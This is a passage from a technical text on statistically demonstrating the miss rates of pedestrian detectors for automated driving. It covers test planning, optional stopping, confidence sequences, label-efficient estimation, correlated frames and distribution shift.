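| 1 | 4.7/*p* | 5% | 31% | 67% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3/*p* | 5% | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5/*p* | 5% | 57% | 95% | over 99% |
| 12 | 19.4/*p* | 5% | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

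To choose a plan, developers need a guess at the detector's true rate, which they can take from development data. They then choose the smallest plan that would give a detector with that rate a good enough chance of passing, say 80%. A wrong guess affects only the chance of passing, and the bound remains valid because the 5% in the third column doesn't depend on the guess.

Suppose the requirement is a miss rate of at most 0.4% and the developers believe their detector's rate is 0.2%. A plan that allows no misses needs 748 encounters, and the detector will probably fail it. A plan that allows 12 misses needs about 4,860, and the detector has an 82% chance of passing. If improving the detector to 0.04% costs less than labelling 4,000 more encounters, the developers should improve it first, because it would then have a 92% chance of passing a plan that allows one miss and needs about 1,190 encounters.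 A plan that allows no misses makes sense mainly when the developers expect the detector to be far better than required, or when they can't afford to label more encounters.

The developers can stop testing early if the misses exceed the allowed number, because no further result could turn the failure into a pass.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Developers can misuse the sample-size table by extending a test after each miss. For example, they plan a test that allows no errors, record one miss near the end, and extend the test to 4.7/*p* trials, where one miss is acceptable. After a second miss, they extend it to 6.3/*p*. Each bound uses the correct formula, but the procedure no longer has 95% confidence. A detector exactly at the target rate has a 5% chance of passing at the first check and about a 12% chance of passing by the fifth.

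If testing could continue indefinitely, a detector whose true rate equals the target would be certain to pass at some point. Its observed rate fluctuates around the target, and the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far such averages stray, implies that the rate will eventually fall far enough below the target for the detector to pass. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to show that the mistake affects all the usual intervals, including Clopper–Pearson. The paper identifies the mistake in six published methods for verifying systems from samples, all of which gather data until an interval is narrow enough. A seventh method divided the error probability correctly in its published description, but not in its original code.

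Repairing an error and keeping the old passes is worse. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% would miss about ten pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Suppose the developers retrain it after each miss until it detects that pedestrian, then count the encounter as a pass. They end with 1,000 passes and a bound of 0.30%, whatever detector they started with. The retraining may have fixed little beyond those ten misses, and it may have introduced new errors in encounters that only earlier versions passed.

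Even if each repaired version is tested on new encounters, every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If ten versions in a row are all exactly at the target rate, the chance that at least one passes a 95% test is 40%. The developers can prevent this by halving the allowed chance of a lucky pass each time: 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The total then stays below 5% however many attempts they make. If passing requires zero errors, the first three attempts need 3.7/*p*, 4.4/*p* and 5.1/*p* trials, so each failure adds 0.7/*p* trials to the next test.

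### Bounds that allow repeated looks

Developers who want to check one fixed detector at a few planned points can use the union bound. Five checks at 99% confidence each give at least 95% confidence overall, so the developers can stop at any of the five, but an error-free record needs 4.6/*p* trials instead of 3.0/*p*.

A confidence sequence lets testers check the results after every trial. For an ordinary bound *U*ₙ, the true rate lies at or below *U*ₙ with probability at least 95% for each sample size *n* fixed in advance. For a confidence sequence, the true rate lies at or below *all* the bounds *U*₁, *U*₂, *U*₃ and so on with probability at least 95%. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that this is equivalent to having a valid bound whenever one stops, for whatever reason.

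One of the constructions that Kueffner and colleagues test is easiest to picture as a bet. A gambler starts with one euro and bets, trial by trial, against the claim that the miss rate is *q*, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros, a result known as Ville's inequality. The developers can therefore discard *q* as soon as the fortune reaches 20 euros, and the bound is the highest rate that they haven't discarded. If the gambler spreads the first euro evenly over all possible miss rates, the fortune after *k* misses in *n* trials is

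1 / [(*n* + 1) · P(*K* = *k*)],

where P(*K* = *k*) is the binomial probability of *k* misses at a rate of *q*.

Being able to check the results at any time makes the bound wider. For 1,000 encounters without a miss, this bound is 0.99%, compared with 0.30% for Clopper–Pearson. For two misses, it is 1.45% instead of 0.63%. Much of the difference comes from spreading the stake evenly, which wastes the gambler's money on miss rates of 30% or 80%. If the stake instead follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1,000, which has a mean of about 0.1%, the bounds fall to 0.37% and 0.87%. The guarantee holds even if this guess about the miss rate is wrong, provided that the developers choose it before the test. If the guess is centred on the target rate *p*, demonstrating that rate takes about 4.7/*p* trials without a miss, instead of 3.0/*p*.

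As a test gets longer, the extra width grows relative to the ordinary interval, but very slowly. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives sequences whose width shrinks like 1/√*n*, as an ordinary interval's does, apart from logarithmic factors. In experiments with up to 100,000 samples, Kueffner and colleagues found that the best sequences lost surprisingly little precision compared with a Clopper–Pearson interval computed only once. But the results they highlight are for nearly uniform distributions, in which every outcome is far more common than a missed pedestrian.

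The ordinary bound is better for a test with a fixed budget and one decision at the end. A confidence sequence suits a fleet that keeps collecting labelled encounters, where someone will look at the results every week regardless of the plan.

### Billions of miles and trillions of frames

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock apply the zero-error formula to whole vehicles. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

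That is the shortest possible test, and Kalra and Paddock also calculate what more realistic questions require:

| What the test should achieve | Miles |
|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths in the test | 275 million |
| Estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower, with a 50% chance of success | 5 billion |
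| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion |
| Show that a rate 5% below the human one is lower, with an 80% chance of success | 215 billion |

Most of these distances are long because the cars are only slightly better than the standard they have to beat. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so demonstrating an improvement one quarter as large takes about 19 times as many miles. Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because they are calculated as if the human death rate were known and constant. That rate had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

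The required mileage is manageable for more common events. Showing that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same fleet would drive in two months.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, ask the same question about perception in Germany, and count labelled camera frames instead of miles. They multiply five factors:

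| Factor | Best case | Worst case | Basis | Frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Official figures for 2019; the worst case is ad hoc | – |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | Ad hoc | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ to 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Statistical factor, ln(1/α) | 3.0 (95% confidence) | 9.2 (99.99%) | Zero-error formula | 7.5 × 10¹⁰ to 2.3 × 10¹³ |
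| How much safer than a human | 10 times | 100 times | Ad hoc | 7.5 × 10¹¹ to 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Perception's share of the tolerable risk | 1/2 | 1/10 | Ad hoc | 1.5 × 10¹² to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |

The distance per death is longer in the worst case because an accident can kill several people, many of whom did not cause it. The average driver therefore covers more than 250 million kilometres per fatal accident caused. The frame spacing reflects a guess about correlation. The scene is nearly the same after one metre, and probably different enough after ten to count as new evidence. The next section explains how to measure this correlation. The demand for extra safety is a guess about what the public will accept, and Gottschalk and colleagues call for ethical research and political debate on it.

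The result is between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames. The worst case is about 15,000 times the best, and the choice of confidence level accounts for only a factor of three. The ad hoc choices account for the remaining factor of about 5,000, so the range is better read as an illustration than as an estimate with error bars.

To estimate the cost, they assume that a person needs between 5 minutes per frame, for quick boxes around objects, and 90 minutes, for a label on every pixel. They set wages between the German minimum of €9.19 an hour and an ad hoc €15. Each frame then costs €0.775 to €22.50. The total in the best case is €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The worst case in their table is €518,000 trillion, although their text gives a tenth of that, apparently by mistake.

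The two studies largely agree, despite their different headline figures. At ten metres per frame, 1.5 trillion frames cover 15 billion kilometres, about 34 times Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. A factor of 20 comes from requiring ten times the safety and giving perception half of the tolerable risk. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from the difference between German and American death rates.

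Both studies look for evidence that depends on as few assumptions as possible, so they don't show that a useful test of a detector is impossible. For this reason, Gottschalk and colleagues don't skip frames without relevant road users, since fatal accidents with autopilots have happened in situations that looked harmless to people. The target of 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter relies on more assumptions and needs far less labelling. Paying one person the German minimum wage to watch its 15 million hours of driving once would cost about €140 million. Part of the saving comes from a looser target, but most comes from watching the footage once instead of labelling individual frames. At 50 km/h, a frame every ten metres makes 5,000 frames per hour of driving. Labelling them at five minutes each would take 417 hours, compared with one hour to watch the footage.

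Gottschalk and colleagues also examine whether redundant perception systems could reduce the amount of data, which a later section takes up.

### Getting more from each label

Recording costs much less than labelling, so a developer may have 100,000 recorded encounters but only enough money to label 5,000. Two families of methods use an auxiliary model to make up for some of the missing labels. For each recorded encounter, the model predicts the probability that the detector missed the pedestrian.

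Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, averages the model's predictions over all recorded encounters and then corrects the average with the labelled ones:

estimated miss rate = (average prediction over all encounters) + (average of actual result minus prediction over the labelled encounters).

The actual result is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If the model is too optimistic, the second term is positive and raises the estimate. The method therefore makes no assumption about how good the model is, but the labelled encounters must be a random sample of the same population and the model must not have learned from them. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulates a breach of the last condition with 500 data points. When the model was fitted to the same labels without correction,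 nominal 95% intervals covered the true value about 58% of the time with a tenth of the points labelled. Cross-fitting, which trains the model on one part of the labels and corrects it with another, restored most of the coverage.

A recording alone doesn't show which stretches of road contain a pedestrian, so the number of pedestrians is also uncertain. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) covers this case by extending the method to true-positive and false-positive rates. With enough data, the resulting estimates vary no more than those from the labels alone. The paper also gives versions for when the labelled and unlabelled data have different mixes of conditions.

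*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that using a model's predictions reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. For rare errors this share is small even if the model is useful. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.2%, and the model flags 1% of encounters, which contain half of all the misses. Such a model would be remarkably good, but its *R*² would be only about 5%, because nine out of ten flagged encounters are not misses and half of the misses are not flagged.

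Active testing uses the model to choose which encounters to label. *Active Testing* (2021) points out that this creates a selection bias. In the example, it is most efficient to take about 9% of the labels from the flagged encounters, which would make the unweighted average 0.96% instead of 0.2%. Weighting each result by how unlikely it was to be chosen, as in stratified sampling, removes the bias. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that any advantage over random sampling then comes from lower variance. In the example, the same precision takes about 40% fewer labels. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine active testing with prediction-powered inference.

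The intervals are the weak point. Nearly all of them rely on a normal approximation, like the Wald interval, so they are unreliable when the sample contains few errors. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223, or about 0.16%, were fraudulent. That is close to the miss rate in the running example. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the nominal 95% intervals had these coverages:

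| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Random sampling, no model | 92.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 92.1% |
| Active inference in a fixed order | 82.0% |
| Pro-active inference (chooses each label from the whole pool) | 64.6% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | 63.4% |

A random sample of that size contains between five and six frauds on average, too few for the normal approximation. Wu and colleagues suspect that using a model to choose which cases to label makes this worse. Their model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the active methods seldom selected them for labelling. Whenever a sample contains none of these cases, the estimated rate and its standard error are too low, and the interval ends below the true rate. For a detector, the equivalent is a pedestrian that both the detector and the auxiliary model miss. Underestimating the rate is the most dangerous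 kind of error because it makes the detector look safer than it is.

An exact bound avoids this but gives up most of the saving in labels. Suppose the developers label all the flagged encounters and find no misses. To show a total miss rate below *p*, they still have to bound the rate among the other 99% of encounters, which takes about 3/*p* labels without a miss. They can label fewer only if they trust the model about the encounters it did not flag, and they would then need separate evidence that it is reliable there.

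Active testing is therefore a good way to find failures and compare versions during development. Developers should compute the bound in a safety claim from a random sample of fixed size, using the Clopper–Pearson formula. If they also want the efficiency of an auxiliary model, they should first simulate the whole procedure at the error rate they expect and check how often its upper bound falls below the true rate.

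## Correlated frames and repeated drives

The sample sizes in the previous section are for independent trials, but trials in driving data are rarely independent. At ten frames per second, a six-second encounter gives sixty images of the same pedestrian in the same coat and light. Ten people at one crossing may all stand in the same shadow, and drives on one route share surroundings. If the detector fails on one of these trials, it is more likely to fail on the others, so each adds less information than an independent trial would, and an upper bound that counts them all as independent is too low.

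### How long a miss lasts

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If misses were independent between frames, the chance of missing the pedestrian in five given consecutive frames would be 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If the cause of the first miss persists through all five frames, the chance is close to 1%. Between these extremes, the chance depends on how often a miss continues into the next frame. If it continues half the time, the chance of five misses is 0.01 × 0.5⁴, or 0.06%. If it continues 90% of the time, the chance is 0.66%.

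In real data, a missed frame tends to be followed by another. The 17 missed frames that Oboril and colleagues recorded fell into only three runs, so 14 of the 17 (82%) were followed by another missed frame. If the frames had been independent, the figure would have been 0.07%. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the observed rate is more than a thousand times what independence would give.

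*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) shows a typical pattern in which a car approaches a pedestrian over many frames and the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame until 2.5 seconds before the car would hit them. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car in the KITTI driving data that a laser-based detector lost for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and its black surfaces absorbed the laser light. After those three steps, a tracker that treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, would assign an 11% probability that the car exists, compared with 87.5% if it allows for misses that persist.

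However, a detector's errors don't always persist from one frame to the next. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) ran an early version of the YOLO detector on street-camera images taken one second apart. Over about 20 seconds, while two cars stood in an alley, the detector sometimes reported none, sometimes one and sometimes both. Developers therefore have to measure how persistent their own detector's errors are.

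Simulations of perception errors need the same information. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) switches a simulated detector between detecting an object and missing it, with average durations of up to ten seconds. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), which simulates a traffic light that waits for slow pedestrians, instead applies a 26% miss probability independently in each frame. Five misses in a row then have a probability of 0.1%, whereas a real detector with the same miss rate might miss some pedestrians for the whole crossing.

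### The design effect

Suppose a test consists of groups of *m* trials, such as drives with *m* labelled frames each. Every trial has the same probability *p* of an error, and ρ is the correlation between any two trials in the same group. Trials in different groups are independent. A single trial, scored 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and two trials in the same group have a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The number of errors in a group is a sum of *m* trials, so its variance contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

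*m* · *p*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*m* − 1) · ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = *m* · *p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Without correlation, only the part before the square brackets would remain. The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research, where interviewers often question several people in the same neighbourhood. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

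Suppose developers label 50,000 frames from 500 drives, 100 per drive, and find no errors. If the frames were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate per frame would be 0.006%. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 and the effective sample size is about 2,400, so the bound rises to about 0.125%.

A formula that Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, apply to pairs of sensors makes ρ easier to interpret. It works equally well for pairs of frames. If *q* is the probability that one frame is wrong given that another frame from the same drive is wrong, then

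ρ = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

When errors are rare, ρ nearly equals *q*. A correlation of 0.2 then means that if one frame in a drive is wrong, each other frame in that drive has about a 20% chance of being wrong too. The design effect is then roughly the number of wrong frames in a drive, averaged over wrong frames rather than over drives.

When the data contain errors, the design effect can be estimated as approximately Σ*k*ᵢ² / Σ*k*ᵢ, where *k*ᵢ is the number of wrong frames in drive *i*. Suppose that five of the 500 drives contain 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 wrong frames, and the others none. The estimate is 2,750/100 = 27.5, so the 100 errors in 50,000 frames carry about as much information as 3.6 errors in 1,818 independent frames. With these numbers, the Clopper–Pearson formula, which also accepts fractions, gives a bound of about 0.48%. Treating the frames as independent would give 0.24%.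 The estimated design effect is uncertain because it depends on only five drives. Without the worst of them, it would be 19.

Developers can also measure how the correlation decreases with distance. For every wrong frame, they check whether the frame one metre further on is also wrong, then the frame two metres on, and so on. Once the share of wrong frames has fallen to the overall error rate, frames that far apart are roughly uncorrelated. This measured distance would replace the guess by Gottschalk and colleagues that frames ten metres apart count as new evidence.

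### Why a clean test hides the correlation

A test without errors contains no wrong frame from which to start such a count, so it provides no estimate of ρ. The bound depends heavily on the value that the developers assume:

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.006% |
| 0.01 | 25,100 | 0.012% |
| 0.05 | 8,400 | 0.036% |
| 0.2 | 2,400 | 0.125% |
| 0.5 | 990 | 0.30% |
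| 1 | 500 | 0.60% |

The last row is the same as counting each drive as one trial, which needs no assumption about the correlation within drives. When every drive supplies the same number of frames, the share of wrong frames can't exceed the share of drives with at least one wrong frame, which 500 clean drives bound at 0.6%. If the developers want a bound below 0.6%, they have to justify a lower ρ with other evidence, for instance from an earlier version that made more errors. But retraining may have changed the correlation since then by removing scattered errors and leaving the persistent ones.

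Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine the extreme case for safety software. In their model, a failure occurs with probability *x* on each test and leads to another failure on the next test with probability λ. The probability of *n* tests without failure is

(1 − *x*) · [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]^(*n* − 1).

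If λ = *x*, the tests are independent and the probability of passing all *n* is (1 − *x*)^*n*. If λ = 1, the probability is 1 − *x* for any *n*, because every test has the same result as the first. Software that fails on one demand in 1,000 would then pass a million tests with probability 99.9%, so testing for longer adds no confidence.

They also calculate how confident a cautious Bayesian assessor could be in the software if the assessor thinks the tests are probably independent but gives a 5% probability to positive correlation. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. Software with even a tiny failure rate would eventually fail if the tests were independent, so an extremely long clean record fits the correlated explanation better.

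That decline depends on a prior that gives no probability to fault-free software. Salako and Zhao report that preliminary results agree much better with the independent case when the assessor allows for fault-free software. The warning still applies to perception, because few people would claim a zero error rate for a pedestrian detector. In Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor can in some scenarios have more confidence after a few failures than after none, because isolated failures are evidence against strong correlation.

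### Labelling fewer trials from more places

The simplest remedy is to count each encounter once, as in the running example. This removes the correlation between frames of the same encounter but not between encounters. Suppose the 1,000 encounters came from forty drives with 25 encounters each, and the correlation ρ between encounters in the same drive is 0.05. The design effect is then 2.2, and the bound for two misses rises from 0.63% to about 1.0%.

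For errors that don't belong to an encounter, developers can thin the frames, keeping one every few seconds or every few metres. Thinning by distance removes the hundreds of near-identical frames that a car records at a red light. But it also removes from the sample most of the people who cross in front of the waiting car, so thinning by time is better while the car is stopped.

Thinning reduces the labelling work, but the remaining frames are still correlated. Suppose the developers keep only ten of the 100 frames from each drive, and ρ is still 0.2. The effective sample size is then 5,000/2.8, or about 1,790, which is about three quarters of its value with all the frames, for a tenth of the labels. Even an unlimited number of frames per drive would raise the effective sample size only to 1/ρ = 5 per drive, or 2,500 in total. If the correlation falls as frames get further apart, thinning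 loses even less.

Labelling frames from additional drives can narrow the confidence interval even when labelling more frames from the same drives does not. Anglin gives an example for text classifiers, with 400 labelled texts, an accuracy of 90% and ρ = 0.1. The 95% interval is ±4.3 percentage points if each person contributes ten texts, and ±9.3 points if each contributes 50.

The drives may not be independent either. Suppose the 500 drives covered only ten routes, and the detector's errors come from particular places, such as a badly lit crossing. For a claim about the whole city, the cautious approach is to count each route as one trial, and ten trials without errors give an upper bound of 26%. This caution is unnecessary for a shuttle that will only use those ten routes, because only the drives vary.

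### Resampling and models for grouped data

A cluster bootstrap draws whole drives with replacement from the test data, keeps all their frames, and calculates the error rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the error rates as the upper bound. Because frames from one drive stay together, the method doesn't require estimating ρ or assuming how errors cluster within a drive. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the frames within each chosen drive, which usually widens the interval.

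Both methods fail when there are very few errors. Like the ordinary bootstrap, they give a bound of zero if the test contains no errors. If one drive in 500 contains errors, the bootstrap's bound on the share of such drives is three in 500, or 0.6%, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.95%.

Anglin proposes adding an artificial group, with one correct trial and one error, to the data before resampling. This works well in her simulations, where about one text in ten is wrong. It isn't enough for testing a detector that rarely fails, because an artificial drive with one wrong frame raises the error rate far less than a real bad drive with twenty.

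A beta-binomial model instead gives each drive its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters follow from *p* and ρ, and applies the binomial formula within the drive. Multilevel models extend this to several layers, such as frames within encounters, encounters within drives and drives within routes, and can include causes such as rain. They can show which layer contributes most of the correlation, and therefore whether to spend the next budget on more drives or more routes.

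These models need enough errors to estimate that structure. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a tutorial for medical studies, advises caution with multilevel models in small samples. It adds that the usual variance formulas for grouped data break down when a proportion is close to 0 or 1, and that nobody had tested its suggested alternatives on grouped data.

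The methods give very different bounds for the 500 clean drives:

| Method | 95% upper bound on the error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | 0% |
| Cluster bootstrap with Anglin's artificial group | 0.006% |
| Frames as independent trials | 0.006% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.2 | 0.044% |
| Effective sample size, ρ = 0.2 | 0.125% |
| One trial per drive | 0.60% |

The beta-binomial model and the effective sample size use the same ρ, but the effective sample size gives a bound almost three times as high. At low error rates, a bad drive has about seven wrong frames on average under the beta-binomial model. The higher bound allows for the worst case, in which every bad drive has about 21. The errors then fall in fewer drives, so a test is more likely to miss them all. Test data with no errors can't be used to tell which pattern is right, so the higher bound is safer, provided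 the developers can justify their value of ρ.

### How well the corrections work

Anglin tested several of these methods on simulated text classifications, with several texts from each person. The success rate varied between people, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives a ρ of about 0.1. She drew samples of 5 to 50 people with about 3 or 30 texts each, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each sample size.

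With about 30 texts per person, 95% Agresti–Coull intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Replacing the number of texts with the effective sample size removed most of the error, but a second correction was necessary because the estimated variance is uncertain when there are few groups. Anglin therefore multiplies the effective sample size by (*z*/*t*)², where *z* is the normal quantile (1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval) and *t* is the corresponding quantile of Student's *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. This reduces the effective sample size by about 12% for 20 groups and by half for five.

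The coverages for 20 people with about 30 texts each were:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull with effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull with both corrections | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with an artificial group | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with an artificial group | 94.7% |

With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap with an artificial group was good enough and gave narrower intervals than the hierarchical bootstrap. Anglin therefore recommends this cluster bootstrap for small groups, and the doubly corrected Agresti–Coull or Wilson interval for larger ones.

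The results show that even a modest correlation can do a lot of damage, but they are weaker evidence that the corrections would work for a pedestrian detector. The simulations use one average success rate and one value of ρ, and 20 people with 30 texts each produce about 60 errors in total. A good detector may make only two errors, which would make the estimate of ρ the weakest part of the calculation.

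### Dependent errors in test-drive planning

Berk and colleagues account for dependence between errors when planning a test drive. They group its causes by duration. A low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object affects a sensor for a few seconds and produces runs of errors. Weather lasts for minutes or hours and changes how often such runs begin.

For the short causes, they count runs instead of single measurement cycles. Let λ₁ be the hourly rate of runs with at least one wrong cycle, λ₂ the rate of runs with at least two, and so on. Each rate follows from the one before:

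λⱼ = λⱼ₋₁ × P(cycle *j* is also wrong, given that the previous *j* − 1 were)

Suppose runs of errors begin ten times an hour and each error has an 80% chance of continuing into the next cycle. Runs of at least five cycles then occur about four times an hour (10 × 0.8⁴). The chance of continuing may rise during a run, because an error that has already lasted four cycles probably has a lasting cause. The formula allows for this, since each probability depends on the whole run so far.

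If only runs of five or more consecutive errors are dangerous, the developers count each such run as a single event. Long runs are rare, so Berk and colleagues treat their number as approximately Poisson and apply the bound for errors per hour. With a Jeffreys prior, they need 19.2 million hours without a dangerous error to show with 95% probability that the rate is below their target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The exact Poisson bound would require 30 million hours at 95% confidence. Dependence between cycles doesn't lengthen the test, because a run of dependent errors already counts as one event.

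For the slow causes, they divide the test time according to the climate. In their example region, it is sunny 65% of the time, rainy 15%, cloudy 15% and snowy 5%, so 960,000 of the 19.2 million test hours must be in snow. The average error rate then reflects the region's weather, even if the sensor performs much worse in snow.

This treatment still assumes that separate runs are independent, which fails if the same low sun causes several of them or if all the snow hours come from one winter on a few roads. The developers can then group the runs by drive or by stretch of weather and apply the design effect to the groups. The paper also models errors that several sensors make at the same moment. These errors matter for redundant systems, and a later section covers them.

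## When deployment data differ from the test data

Allowing for correlated trials makes a bound valid for the population the developers sampled, but the car may go on to work in a different one. The Clopper–Pearson formula uses only the number of misses, the number of encounters and the confidence level, so it gives the same bound whether the coming winter is bright or dark. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses such bounds to decide which answers of an image classifier to accept, and states the condition explicitly: the labelled images and all future images must be independent draws from one population. (Despite the name, the experiments include no shifted images.)

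### Three kinds of shift

Each trial consists of an image and a correct answer. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) defines the standard kinds of distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of image is | The correct answer for a given image | The car drives more at night |
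| Label shift, or prevalence shift | How common each correct answer is | What pedestrians and empty roads look like | The car moves to a district with fewer pedestrians |
| Concept shift | The correct answer for a given image | How common each kind of image is | An authority decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians |

Covariate shift raises the miss rate if the detector is worse on the images that become more common. Concept shift can raise it overnight. If a new rule counts scooter riders as pedestrians, a detector that was right to ignore them starts missing pedestrians, although the streets look the same.

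Pure label shift leaves the miss rate and the false-alarm rate unchanged, but it changes the share of reports that are false. In the first test of the running example, a fifth of the road stretches contained a pedestrian, and 12 of the detector's 1,010 reports (1.2%) were false. If only one stretch in a hundred contained a pedestrian, about 23% of reports would be false at the same two error rates.

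Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. Winter, for example, brings longer nights, fewer pedestrians and darker coats together. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a further kind, sub-population shift, in which the same groups occur in new proportions. This is the easiest kind to correct, provided the developers know the groups and have tested the detector on each.

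### More driving at night

Suppose the developers run a larger test with 9,000 encounters by day and 1,000 by night:

| | Encounters | Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 9 | 0.10% | 0.19% (97.5% confidence) |
| Night | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% | 1.83% (97.5% confidence) |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% | 0.28% (95% confidence) |

The pooled bound of 0.28% holds for a car that meets a tenth of its pedestrians at night. If that share rises to 30%, the expected miss rate is

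0.7 × 0.10% + 0.3 × 1.00% = 0.37%,

which is above the bound. A larger test wouldn't help. With a hundred times as many encounters and the same observed rates, the pooled bound would be about 0.20%, even further below the expected 0.37%.

The developers can correct for the change by bounding day and night separately and combining the two bounds in the new proportions. Each bound has 97.5% confidence, so by the union bound both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The result is

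0.7 × 0.19% + 0.3 × 1.83% = 0.68%.

This is valid as long as the miss rates within day and night stay the same. Only a tenth of the data came from night encounters, but they account for four fifths of the result, so further testing should concentrate on them. Another 2,000 night encounters with the same observed miss rate would lower the bound from 0.68% to 0.56%, while another 2,000 day encounters would lower it only to 0.67%.

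If the developers don't know the future share of night encounters but are confident that it will be at most 40%, they can use that figure to claim a miss rate of at most 0.85%. The claim also holds for any smaller share. If the mix stays at the original 90% day and 10% night, however, the separate bounds give a weaker claim, combining to 0.35% instead of 0.28%.

### Weighting individual trials

Importance weighting applies the same correction to individual trials. Each trial's weight is the frequency of its conditions in deployment divided by their frequency in the test. Here a day encounter has a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and a night encounter 0.3/0.1 = 3. The weighted number of misses is 9 × 0.78 + 10 × 3 = 37, which gives the expected rate of 0.37% again.

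Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few trials then have a large influence. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²,

where *w* is the weight of each trial. In the example, Σ*w* is 10,000 and Σ*w*² is about 14,444, so the effective sample size is about 6,900. A more drastic shift costs far more. If half of all deployment encounters took place in conditions that made up 1% of the test, 10,000 trials would have an effective sample size of about 400.

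Even 6,900 is too high an effective sample size for the miss rate. The formula that gives 6,900 depends only on the weights, but the misses are concentrated among the night encounters, which have the large weights. The weighted estimate of 0.37% has a standard deviation of about 0.097 percentage points, the same as an unweighted estimate from about 3,900 trials. Using 6,900 trials in the Clopper–Pearson formula would therefore give a bound of about 0.51%, which is too low.

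Weights are more useful when conditions vary continuously, as brightness does, than when they fall into a few groups. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, recall that weighting by the true ratio restores the guarantee of conformal prediction under covariate shift. Nobody knows the true ratio for camera images, so developers have to estimate it, for example by training a second network to tell deployment images from test images. Errors in that network then carry over to the bound.

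Weighting the test data cannot make up for conditions that are absent from it. If the car meets snow and the test had none, the ratio of snow's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the test is infinite. The usual measure of concept shift also becomes ill-defined when the two populations don't cover the same inputs, according to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026). In this example, the test data contain no relation between snowy images and correct answers to compare with the one in deployment.

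### Worst-case bounds

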